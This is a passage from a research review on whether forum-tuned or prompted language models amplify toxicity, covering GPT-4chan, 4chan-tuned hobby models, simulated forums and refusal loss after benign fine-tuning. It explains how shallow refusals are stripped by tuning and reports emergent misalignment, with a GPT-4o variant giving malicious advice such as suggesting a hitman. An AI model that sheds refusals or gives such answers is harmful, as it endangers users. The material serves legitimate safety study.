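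The WallStreetBets model wrote 18 of the 20 most toxic outputs in the study. According to Wald and Pfahler, nearly everything it produced was abusive or about banning a user from Reddit. Its average toxicity of 0.40 could fit that description if Detoxify gave the ban messages low scores. Those messages may have been realistic. The archive runs from December 2020 to February 2021, which includes the GameStop trading frenzy, when many newcomers joined the forum. Anyone who opened a thread there by asking for opinions on women might well have been told to expect a ban. Searching the archive for ban notices would show whether the model overproduced them, without requiring a toxicity classifier.

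A model's attitude can change even when its toxicity score stays low. Before tuning, the model's average sentiment was 0.300 for prompts about Christians and 0.170 for prompts about Muslims. After tuning on ChristianChat, the averages were 0.316 and 0.080. The gap nearly doubled, although the output was hardly more toxic. The Ummah model's averages were almost equal, at 0.174 for Christians and 0.143 for Muslims.

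Tuning also shrank some of the biases GPT-Neo started with. The untuned model was much more positive about rich people than about poor people, with a gap of 0.42. All six tuned models had smaller gaps, between 0.09 and 0.27.

The individual scores may be unreliable. VADER gave one WallStreetBets output a clearly positive sentiment score of 0.649, even though it insulted women with a slur for disabled people. The same model's outputs about Jews had more positive sentiment than its outputs about Christians or Muslims, but they also had the highest average Detoxify score for attacks on a group's identity across all the models and all three religions.

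### What demographic prompts leave out

Few threads on a trading forum begin with "My friends are bisexual". Replies to such a post could be far more hostile than the forum's ordinary talk. The model may also have seen so few examples that it relies on what GPT-Neo learned from the web. Either way, the 0.403 in the table measures how the model responds to an unusual kind of post, so dividing it by the share of toxic comments in the whole archive would not give a valid measure of amplification.

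Wald and Pfahler's results lack a base rate, which would come from finding the archived posts that mention each group and scoring the replies. They generated text partly to avoid that work, since a prompt names the group and nobody has to classify posts by group. This makes their method quick and easy to repeat on a new forum.

The output settings would have complicated a comparison anyway. Every output had to be 25 to 50 words long, while Reddit users' replies in Baheti and colleagues' threads averaged 13, so the models had more room to say something abusive. The software also stopped the models from repeating any three-token sequence within an output, which ruled out chants and some copypasta.

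Longer-trained models tend to ignore prompts and write about the forum's niche themes, which could also distort a bias test, though the study gives no figures for this. A model that answers a question about Muslims by talking about stock options would look less hostile to Muslims, even though it would be exaggerating the forum's main subject. The authors suggest testing versions of a model saved at different points in training to see when the prompts stop having an effect.

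### Matching a group's opinions

Opinions are easier to check than manners because pollsters already ask about them. In CommunityLM (2022), Jiang and colleagues tuned GPT-style models on text from Democrats and Republicans. According to Wald and Pfahler, the researchers wrote prompts based on survey questions, generated responses for each community, and used the average sentiment of those responses as the community's stance towards a person or group. These stances can be compared with partisans' survey answers.

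Agreement with a survey would show that tuning had captured which party likes which politician, but the models could still exaggerate the difference. For example, if Republicans rate a politician at 60 out of 100 and Democrats at 40, models that imply ratings of 90 and 10 put the parties in the right order but make the gap four times as wide. Models could also come out more partisan than the survey even if they had learned the text perfectly, because a survey counts each respondent about equally, while frequent posters are over-represented in the text. Average sentiment also does not measure how many of the answers are abusive.

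### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, who explains AI research on YouTube, made GPT-4chan by tuning GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, on the /pol/ archive that Papasavva and colleagues had published. According to the model card, reproduced on GPT-3 Demo's *GPT-4chan* page, he trained it for one pass through the data. The intended use listed there is to reproduce text "according to the distribution of its input data", which amounts to an amplification ratio of 1. Theory also predicts roughly faithful rates for a base model trained lightly on a huge archive, as this one was.

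Kilcher then ran ten bots on the board. They posted about 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods, a tenth of all posts in that time (Mellor, 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*). Some members suspected a government agent or a team of people, and some argued the account did not respond like a bot. Kilcher said the model "perfectly encapsulated" the board's mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust.

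A model's ability to pass as a forum member is weak evidence of how often it writes abusive posts, because readers judge posts one at a time. A model that wrote abusive posts twice as often as /pol/ users do would still write posts that fit in there.

The bots were detected because they made a number of posts with no text, which the model had learned to do from members who post only a picture. Papasavva and colleagues found that 2.3% of the archive's posts contain no text, so a model that matched this rate would have made about 690 blank posts out of 30,000. Comparing the actual number with 690 would be a simple test of amplification, and the records for it may still exist. Kilcher logged the bots' interactions and offered them to AI researchers, according to a review by The Gradient (2022).

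The review also says that Kilcher released a website for trying the model, the code for running it, the trained model, its scores on standard benchmarks, and a model card warning that offensive output was very likely. None of these gives a toxicity rate that can be compared with the 37% of /pol/ posts that scored above 0.5 on Perspective, and the anecdotal reports are weak evidence of one. One person entered a harmless tweet and got a racial slur back. Another tried four prompts and reported toxic replies to three. A model that wrote toxic replies 37% of the time would produce at least three in four tries about 15% of the time, so that result is compatible with a model that matches /pol/'s rate and with a much more toxic one.

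The result Kilcher promoted most was GPT-4chan's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The model scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3, and Kilcher said in the video that tuning on 4chan "leads to a more truthful model".

The Gradient explains why this does not follow. On the multiple-choice version, all three models did worse than random guessing because they had learned the misconceptions from their training text. Tuning that makes a model forget some of them raises its score towards chance. The review argues that tuning GPT-J on random strings would have raised the score even more. When models write their own answers, the benchmark counts any answer without a false statement as truthful, even if it is irrelevant. The automatic grader, a version of GPT-3, had probably not seen answers like GPT-4chan's. Kilcher later said he had meant to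 expose the benchmark's flaws, and Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, also describes him as criticising it.

### Newer 4chan models

Hobbyists have since tuned larger and more capable models on 4chan. The information about them comes from their makers.

The closest successor to GPT-4chan is frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained on more than two million threads from a cleaned version of the same /pol/ archive. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.3 to 48.5, whereas GPT-4chan's rose. frzr-labs suggests that exposure to conspiracy theories and satire made the model worse at choosing facts. However, scores fell on 11 of the 13 tests that measure accuracy, and the largest drop was in mathematics (from 36.3 to 27.8), where conspiracy theories should matter little. General forgetting explains this pattern at least as well. It could also explain why the two models' TruthfulQA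 scores moved in opposite directions, because forgetting can raise the score of a model that starts below chance but can only lower a stronger model's.

Yotsuba's page includes one direct test of stereotyping, CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matched alternative. The rate rose from 66.5% to 68.9%. This is a small change for a model trained on two million /pol/ threads, perhaps because the test's sentences do not resemble posts on the board.

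frzr-labs reports that the model consistently replicates the board's tone, slang and formatting, but gives no rates. An outside researcher could measure them fairly easily. Given only a marker that opens a thread, Yotsuba writes the whole thread, so its output could be compared with complete archived threads without any problem of matching prompts. The base rate would have to come from the cleaned archive, because cleaning may have changed it. Pictures are a further complication. Many /pol/ threads discuss an image that the model never saw, and frzr-labs thinks this makes some of its output incoherent. Sampling settings matter too. The sample code on the model's page sets the temperature to 0.5, low enough to make a minority register much rarer than it is on the board.

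*GPT4chan Series Release*, by v2ray, presents two other models, with 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their training posts date mostly from 2023 and come from a selection of boards that excludes /pol/, so the 37% figure is not the base rate for these posts. v2ray suggests that people can study 4chan's content by probing the models' outputs. That would work only if the models' rates matched the boards', and the release includes no measurements of either.

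*Assistant_Pepe_70B* (SicariusSicariiStuff, 2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model intended to combine helpfulness with "shitposting" while reducing positivity. The maker says that training included a deliberate negative bias. If this model turned out to be more hostile than 4chan, the cause could be the maker's design instead of the forum's text.

The page is mainly about the model's intelligence. The model outscored the Llama assistants it was compared with on one public leaderboard, and it answered two trick questions that its base model could not. The maker links such results to the 4chan data. But a 32-billion-parameter version trained on the same data never got both questions right, so the data alone cannot explain the correct answers. Two questions are also a very small test, especially since the maker chose this model from several competing versions.

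None of these releases compares the model's posts with held-out posts from its own training boards. None reports a control model tuned on the same amount of ordinary forum text, which would help separate the effect of 4chan from the effect of casual conversation in general. The Yotsuba release includes test results from before and after tuning, but the tests used benchmark questions rather than forum threads.

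### A simulated Voat

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) mainly set out to compare simulated posts with real ones in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. They simulated the technology forum of Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with its safety restrictions removed. They used prompts to give each simulated member an age, an education, interests, a right-of-centre political leaning and a level of toxicity, and did not tune the model on Voat. They compared 30 simulations of 30 days each with 30 real periods of the same length. The table shows average toxicity scores from a single classifier.

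| Text | Simulated | Real | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 | 3.8 |
| Comments | 0.161 | 0.189 | 0.85 |
| All text | 0.143 | 0.119 | 1.2 |

The overall ratio of 1.2 averages a large excess in opening posts with a shortfall in comments, so it does not indicate mild amplification throughout. Tomašević and colleagues suggest that the personas, the prompts for opening posts and the supplied links encouraged confrontational openings. The format may also have contributed, because simulated members who shared a link wrote a commentary on the article, whereas people on such sites often post little more than the headline.

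In a separate set of 10-day runs, switching to neutral personas lowered average toxicity by 47%. Removing only the personas' political leanings lowered it by 17%, which was within the margin of error, and changing the temperature made little difference. Before these changes, average toxicity in the 10-day runs was 0.459, far higher than in the longer runs. The same model can therefore look much milder or much harsher than Voat depending on how the researchers set up the simulation.

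Later comments in the simulated threads were no more toxic than earlier ones once the researchers allowed for the difference between comments and opening posts. Each simulated member saw at most three earlier items in a thread, so quarrels had little opportunity to grow.

The simulation also lacked Voat's dominant regulars. In a typical period, the most active 1% of real users wrote 30% of the opening posts, compared with 5% in the simulation. The simulation could therefore have matched Voat's overall toxicity while distributing it very differently among members.

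### Right on average, wrong post by post

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, tested how well two of Google's Gemini models could imitate 207 Reddit communities. They collected 9,947 popular comments on COVID-19 news from 2020 and had the models comment on the same articles. The models saw the article alone, the article and the subreddit's name, or both plus the subreddit's description and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5 labelled the tone of the real and simulated comments.

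About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. Given only the article, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sarcastic 37% of the time, about 1.7 times the real rate. Adding the subreddit's name lowered the figure to 30%, and adding the description and reasoning lowered it to 22%, almost exactly the real rate. But the simulated tone also became less likely to match any of the real comments on the same article, falling from 36% to 31%, so the model came closer to the community's overall rate of sarcasm without getting better at predicting which news would prompt it.

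The models had the same weakness with attitudes. Extra context helped them reproduce which communities were more positive or negative on average, but they matched a community's attitude to an individual article only 59% to 63% of the time. Copying the most upvoted real comment would have scored 68%, and choosing tones at random 40%. The models also tended to react negatively to news that the community had not taken badly.

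The simulated comments were considerably less varied than the real ones. The study found 328 distinct tones in the real comments and between 112 and 139 in the models' comments, but this overstates the difference because there were more than four times as many real comments. Counting only the most upvoted real comment on each post makes the sample sizes equal and leaves 206 real tones. By that comparison, the models produced roughly half to two thirds as many tones as the real commenters.

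When Wen and colleagues told the newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which subreddit it was imitating, its match with the real tones improved for 95 communities and got worse for 75. An average over many forums can therefore be a poor guide to any particular one.

### Disappearing dissent

A prompted assistant can also make a community look more harmonious than it is. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) had GPT-4 replace 2016 comments in two subreddits, one supporting Donald Trump and the other Hillary Clinton. They gave the model the thread and the real author's comments from the previous year.

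In those earlier comments, 22.3% of users in the Trump forum and 11.0% in the Clinton forum had leaned against the forum's candidate. The generated comments contained almost no such dissent. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4 an invented history of strong opposition, fewer than 30% of its comments opposed the candidate. No more than about 1% of its comments were classified as violent.

The experiment shows that a simulated forum can lose its internal critics and its most violent posts together, so a low rate of abuse does not mean a simulation is balanced. Approval training is a likely cause, and the researchers cite it to explain the lack of violence. However, they also set the temperature to zero, which tends to remove minority views whatever the model has learned, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

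### Emotional tone as a giveaway

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used both prompting and fine-tuning to have nine open models write one-sentence replies in the style of users on X, Bluesky and the subreddit r/politics. They then trained a classifier to tell the generated replies from human ones. If the imitation were perfect, the classifier would be right only half the time.

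When the prompt contained only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Adding ten of the user's past replies made the models harder to detect, and so did adding relevant earlier posts. Fine-tuning, added last, helped the assistants in particular but made some base models easier to detect. The researchers never tested fine-tuning without the elaborate prompts, so this result is little evidence about a base model that simply continues a thread. Overall, base models came closest to human writing, and a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than much smaller ones.

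Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on measurable features such as word length, emoji and toxicity scores to find out which ones distinguished the models' text from people's. Toxicity was among the most useful features on all three platforms. In the best set-ups for X and r/politics, its relative importance grew as the models got better at hashtags and emoji. Positive and negative emotion also still distinguished some models from people.

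The study does not report whether the models were more or less toxic than people, so this result does not show amplification. A classifier could tell the two apart by toxicity even if their average scores were equal, for example if people's replies were mostly harmless with a few very abusive ones and a model's were all slightly rude. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which on its own would make rare abusive replies somewhat rarer.

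The researchers had each model write 20 candidate replies, then picked the one whose style seemed most human and the one whose meaning was closest to the real reply. These were the same candidate only 5% to 10% of the time, when chance alone would give 5%, so selecting for human style did little or nothing to select for accurate meaning. A forum model could therefore have a convincing style and still misrepresent what members would have said.

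### The comparisons side by side

Comparisons with a model's own training text are rare, and most involve older or more general models. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's general model Gopher, includes one. Without a prompt, the model did not amplify the toxicity of its training data, and larger versions were no more toxic than smaller ones. But when prompts were toxic, larger models responded with more toxicity. The table includes this result and the main comparisons from earlier studies. The Voat ratios compare average scores, and the other ratios compare shares.

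| Study or model | Tuned or prompted | Comparison made | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald and Pfahler | Tuned on six communities | Untuned model, and social groups within each model | Toxicity from almost unchanged to nearly seven times the untuned model's; no comparison with the forums |
| CommunityLM | Tuned on Democrats and Republicans | Stances on survey-based questions | Measures opinion, not toxicity |
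| GPT-4chan | Tuned on /pol/ | Other models on benchmarks | No toxicity rate in the release |
| frzr-labs (Yotsuba) | Tuned on /pol/ | Untuned model on benchmarks | Slightly more stereotyping; no toxicity rate |
| v2ray | Tuned on other 4chan boards | None reported | None reported |
| *Assistant_Pepe_70B* | Tuned partly on 4chan data | Other models on a leaderboard | No toxicity rate |
| Henderson and colleagues | Trained on Twitter | Training data | Ratios of 1.12 and 0.99 with random sampling |
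| Xu and colleagues | Trained on Reddit | Users' replies to the same threads | 1.17 by classifier, 0.56 by word list |
| Taori and Hashimoto | Tuned on web text | Text from the same collection | 0.63 |
| *Scaling Language Models* | General training, no prompt | Training data | No amplification |
| Tomašević and colleagues | Prompted | Matched periods on Voat | 3.8 for opening posts, 0.85 for comments |
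| Wen and colleagues | Prompted | Real comments on the same news | Sarcasm about 1.7 without community context, about 1 with full context |
| Cirulli and colleagues | Prompted | Users' earlier comments | Dissent almost disappeared |
| Nudo and colleagues | Prompted | The same users' replies | Two of six models more toxic than the users when shown their past tweets |
| Pagan and colleagues | Both | Real replies | Toxicity differed, direction not reported |

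## How tuning on forum text weakens refusals

Tuning a safety-trained model on a forum's posts can weaken its refusals, even if the members are polite and never discuss anything dangerous. This weakening can distort the amplification ratio, although it is not itself amplification. Safety training usually also makes a model more polite, so a model that loses some of that training may become ruder whatever the forum is like.

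### Refusals lost after harmless tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the first clear evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tuned two assistants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B, with one pass over ordinary collections of instructions and answers. Before and after tuning, they gave the models harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that received the worst rating.

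| Model and tuning data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Refusals generally weakened more when each update changed the weights more or used fewer examples, but more passes through the data did not reliably weaken them further. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected, so a test that covers only one kind of request could miss much of the loss.

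Training on deliberately harmful examples weakened refusals far more than training on Alpaca did, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to about 90%. A forum archive that includes criminal advice might therefore also weaken refusals more than Alpaca did, although the study did not test forum text.

### Why the first words of a reply matter

A likely explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. On a set of harmful answers, the KL divergence between the two versions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

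Base models can already continue a refusal once it has started. The base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma gave harmful responses to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests, but starting each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. Safety training can therefore succeed by making a few opening words more likely, without changing much else.

Neither of the usual training methods corrects this. Example replies written by people rarely start to help and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once almost never produces the later, harmful part of an answer, so it receives no penalty for it. The safety-trained models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% when a reply had already begun with something other than a refusal.

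A simple formula shows why this makes refusals fragile. If r is the chance that a reply to a dangerous request opens with a refusal, and h is the chance that any other opening leads to a harmful answer, then

harmful rate ≈ (1 − r) × h

Suppose that 70% of a model's responses are harmful when it doesn't open with a refusal (h = 0.7). If the model opens with a refusal 99% of the time (r = 0.99), its overall harmful rate is 0.7%. If tuning lowers r to 0.80, the harmful rate rises to 14%, although the model still refuses most of the time.

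Fine-tuning changes a model's predictions most for the opening words of a reply when the training replies begin in ways the model gives low probability. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few updates.

Forum replies usually open with a joke, an insult or an answer, and almost never with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training an assistant on them makes these openings more likely and refusals less likely, and almost no examples in the archive counteract this. The change should also affect some requests that no forum member ever made, because the model uses the same weights for all requests, but the size of that effect has to be tested.

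### Toxicity after ordinary tuning

Tuning can also undo a model's training in politeness. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) trained a LoRA adapter for each of six small assistants from Google, Meta and Microsoft on the Dolly dataset, which has no deliberately toxic content. They then had the models continue 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 chosen for their severe toxicity, and scored the continuations with a hate-speech classifier.

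| Model | Base model | Developer's assistant | Assistant after tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six assistants. Tuning may have undone their safety training, so their rates should return to those of the base models. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 fit this explanation well, but the older Gemma ended up well above its base model. Another possibility is that the assistants learned a style from Dolly, which should make their rates converge. The rates did move closer together, ranging from 0.6% to 6.3% before tuning and from 5.8% to 8.8% after. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

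Suppose someone tunes the Gemma 2 assistant on a forum's text and its toxicity rises from 0.6% to 6%. This increase alone wouldn't show that the forum's content was responsible, because tuning on Dolly produced the same increase without any forum text. Comparing the model with a control tuned on neutral text would show how much of the rise came from the forum.

The same study tested 12 popular variants that other people had made from these assistants. Toxicity predictably rose from 6.3% to 10.0% in a Llama 2 variant whose maker had set out to remove refusals, but it barely changed in a Gemma 2 variant with the same purpose (from 0.6% to 0.8%). In a Phi-3 variant, it rose from 3.5% to 10.0%. On the most toxic prompts, tuning Llama 3.1 for Chinese raised toxicity from 7.2% to 10.2%, but tuning it for German lowered it to 5.7%. None of the variants' makers had published safety results, so users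 could not have known about these changes in advance.

In a larger follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured refusals directly. They tuned small Llama, Qwen and Gemma assistants on 1,000 harmless examples, either in English or translated into one of eight other languages, and tested more than 350 models on 440 harmful requests. Compliance with these requests often doubled in the smallest Gemma model but fell in the smallest Qwen model, which also followed fewer harmless instructions and may have become worse at everything. Across the models, changes in compliance had no consistent relationship with changes in general ability, so a good score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't show that a model still refuses harmful requests.

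The language of the test mattered too. After tuning in Portuguese, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, although tuning the same model in English hardly changed its compliance in English. In about two thirds of cases, compliance rose more when the researchers tuned and tested a model in the same non-English language than when they used English for both. A forum's slang might have a similar effect, though the researchers didn't test this. An evaluator could check by writing some of the harmful requests the way forum members would.

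### What popular tweets did to refusals

The closest experiment to forum tuning is *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, which trained assistants on Twitter posts and made two comparisons. In the first, the junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and a combined total of more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while the control tweets had more than 100 tokens and less engagement. In the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets by quality, putting conspiracy theories, clickbait and superficial posts in the junk group and factual or thoughtful posts in the control group.

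Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers trained four assistants on each set for three passes, using next-token prediction as in pretraining. They then trained them on 5,000 Alpaca examples to restore their ability to follow instructions. GPT-4o rated the assistants' responses to AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. The researchers converted the ratings to a risk score of up to 100, which is not the percentage of requests that a model fulfils.

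| Model | No tweets | Long, unpopular tweets | Short, popular tweets | High-quality tweets | Junk tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 74.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 26.2 |

Much of the damage to Llama occurred without extreme content. Sorting tweets by quality made almost no difference to its score. Ordinary web pages from C4 raised the score to 75.2, half the increase that the short, popular tweets caused, and randomly chosen tweets raised it to 83.1. The 61.4 in the first column probably includes some damage too, because the researchers also tuned that model on Alpaca.

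The toxicity of the tweets does not explain the pattern either. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity was 0.052 for the short, popular tweets and 0.031 for the long, unpopular ones. The high-quality tweets had the lowest average of the four sets, 0.017, yet they weakened Llama's refusals far more than the long, unpopular ones did.

Length seems to have mattered more than popularity. When the researchers selected tweets by length alone, the score was 89.8 for short tweets and 61.2 for long ones. When they selected by popularity alone, it was 71.2 for popular tweets and 64.8 for unpopular ones. Forum replies are often as short as tweets, so a forum's format might weaken refusals whatever its members believe. Mixing in longer text helped only when it made up most of the data. The score was 68.6 when short, popular tweets made up one fifth of the data, about the same as with none, but 89.0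 when they made up half. The researchers gave no margins of error for these scores, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

The results for the other models are less alarming. Short, popular tweets raised the risk score in all four models, but in Qwen2.5 7B they raised it only slightly more than the control tweets did. When the tweets were sorted by quality instead, both the junk and high-quality sets lowered that model's score. In Qwen3 4B, the junk tweets did less damage than the high-quality ones.

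The study's personality results also depend heavily on the model. The researchers measured personality with a multiple-choice test of what the model would do in various situations, scored from 0 to 100.

| Llama 3 8B's score | No tweets | Long, unpopular tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
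| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

Half of the rise in psychopathy also occurred with the control tweets. With short, popular tweets, Qwen2.5 7B's psychopathy score stayed close to zero, and Qwen3 4B's fell from 21.5 to 2.1. These results are too inconsistent to support a general claim that popular posts give models dark personalities.

Further training repaired only part of the damage to Llama. Tuning it on the whole Alpaca collection, about 50,000 examples with 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets, lowered the risk score by about ten points but left it 17.4 points above the baseline. More training on C4 helped less. However, neither collection is designed to teach refusals, and Alpaca had weakened them in the 2023 experiments. So general instruction tuning is a poor repair, but safety training might do better.

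### Tracing the loss to particular examples

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared gradients to look for harmless training examples that could weaken refusals. An example scores high if its gradient points in the same direction as those of a set of unsafe responses, regardless of its content.

They applied this to Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 examples for training assistants, and removed the highest-scoring 20%. They then trained three small models on the rest and attacked each with text computed to defeat refusals. The table shows how often the attack worked.

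| Model | All of Tulu 3 | 20% removed by gradient | 20% removed by a language model judging content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 46% |

The models' general abilities mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full collection. Removing the examples that looked least safe barely helped, which suggests that reading an example often doesn't reveal whether training on it is harmful. If the same holds for forum posts, deleting the rudest ones would do little to preserve refusals.

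Among the examples the researchers removed, those with software error messages, arithmetic word problems, and simple coding tasks were over-represented. This may be because training on direct answers teaches a model to comply at once, which would fit the importance of a reply's first words. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive. They also cite a 2024 study in which a small, gradient-selected set of harmless examples raised attack success to over 70%, compared with 13% for a random set of the same size. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions.

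Even after the removal, the attacks succeeded at least 30% of the time, so the method is only a partial solution. Tulu 3 consists of instructions and answers, and nobody has published a similar analysis of a forum archive. Such an analysis would best start with short replies that answer a question immediately.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to mix examples of refusals into the tuning data. In the 2023 study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, adding 250 such examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 500 examples the rate was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the 5.5% before tuning. The study did not measure how the additions affected performance on Alpaca's own tasks. For a forum model, an obvious risk is that it will start to refuse or lecture in threads where no member would.

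A second approach limits how far tuning can move the model from its original probabilities. Qi and colleagues did this mainly for the first five tokens of a reply. Let R be the tuned model's probability for a token in the training data divided by the original model's. Their method multiplies the usual gradient for that token by

w = 2 ÷ (1 + R^β)

where β sets the strength of the limit. At the start of tuning, R is 1 and so is w, which means that training proceeds as usual. With β = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, w falls to 0.02 by the time a token has become ten times as likely as it was originally, and learning nearly stops. With β = 0.1, the value for later tokens, w is still 0.89 at that point. The first token has an intermediate β of 0.5.

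The table shows the results for Llama 2, which had a harmful rate of 1.5% before tuning.

| Tuning task | Harmful rate, ordinary tuning | Harmful rate, limited tuning | Task score, ordinary tuning | Task score, limited tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

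The limit preserved most refusals but lowered scores slightly on two tasks and by about a tenth in mathematics. Gemma needed little protection, since ordinary tuning on the same tasks never raised its rate of harmful responses above 2.9%.

The drawback could be greater for a forum, because the first words of a post carry much of its tone. If 10% of members' replies open with an insult and the original assistant almost never opens with one, the limit would keep the tuned model's rate well below 10%. The model would then be less abusive than the forum because of the training method, and would lose some harmless greetings and catchphrases for the same reason.

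Smaller weight updates limit drift more crudely. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, cutting the updates to a tenth of their size preserved much more of Llama's ability to find information in long texts. After training on short, popular tweets, the model scored 87.6 instead of 71.0, but it also learned less from the tweets. The researchers did not report how the smaller updates affected refusals.

Before anyone tunes a model, developers can also train it to recover from a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This lowers h in the formula above, the chance that a reply turns harmful once it has opened without a refusal. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, the model completed it 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Llama 2's win rate in a standard comparison with an older OpenAI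 model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model also lost fewer refusals when tuned on harmless data, although harmful data could still undo much of the protection.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training examples in stages instead of all together. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, this raised a measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. Safety training that reaches further into a reply should survive forum tuning better, but the experiment measured resistance to attacks, not to later tuning.

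### Why a base model has no refusals to lose

Forum tuning cannot remove safety training from a base model, because a base model has never had any. The base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma already answered most harmful requests. If a forum-tuned base model does the same, the forum text may not be the cause. Comparing the model before and after tuning might show no change, but the model could still be unsafe.

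Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that damaged assistants tend to return towards their base model's behaviour. He compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, its safety-trained version, and a copy of the safety-trained version that other researchers had tuned on insecure computer code. That tuning made the copy misbehave far beyond programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The base model and the damaged copy gave similar, fairly high probabilities to a harmful sentence, to which the safety-trained version gave a very low probability. A return to base behaviour is probably not the whole explanation, since the older Gemma assistant became more toxic than its base model after tuning on Dolly.

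A base model is better for measuring amplification because its rates of extreme content can change only through what it learns from the forum and what it forgets from pretraining. GPT-4chan and Wald and Pfahler's six community models all started from base models, so lost safety training cannot explain their hostility. Someone who wants a forum model that also refuses dangerous requests would have to teach it refusals after tuning and then measure its rates of extreme content again, because the extra training could change them.

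## When tuning changes behaviour beyond the forum's style

A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful answers to people who ask for them. Some fine-tuned models also give harmful answers to innocent questions, on subjects that were not in their training data. A forum-tuned model with this fault could give malicious advice unlike anything the forum's members wrote.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

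In the best-known case, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But 20% of its answers to selected questions unrelated to programming were also misaligned, meaning malicious, illegal or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. One tuned model suggested a hitman to someone who had had enough of their husband. The effect, which the researchers call emergent misalignment, was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1.

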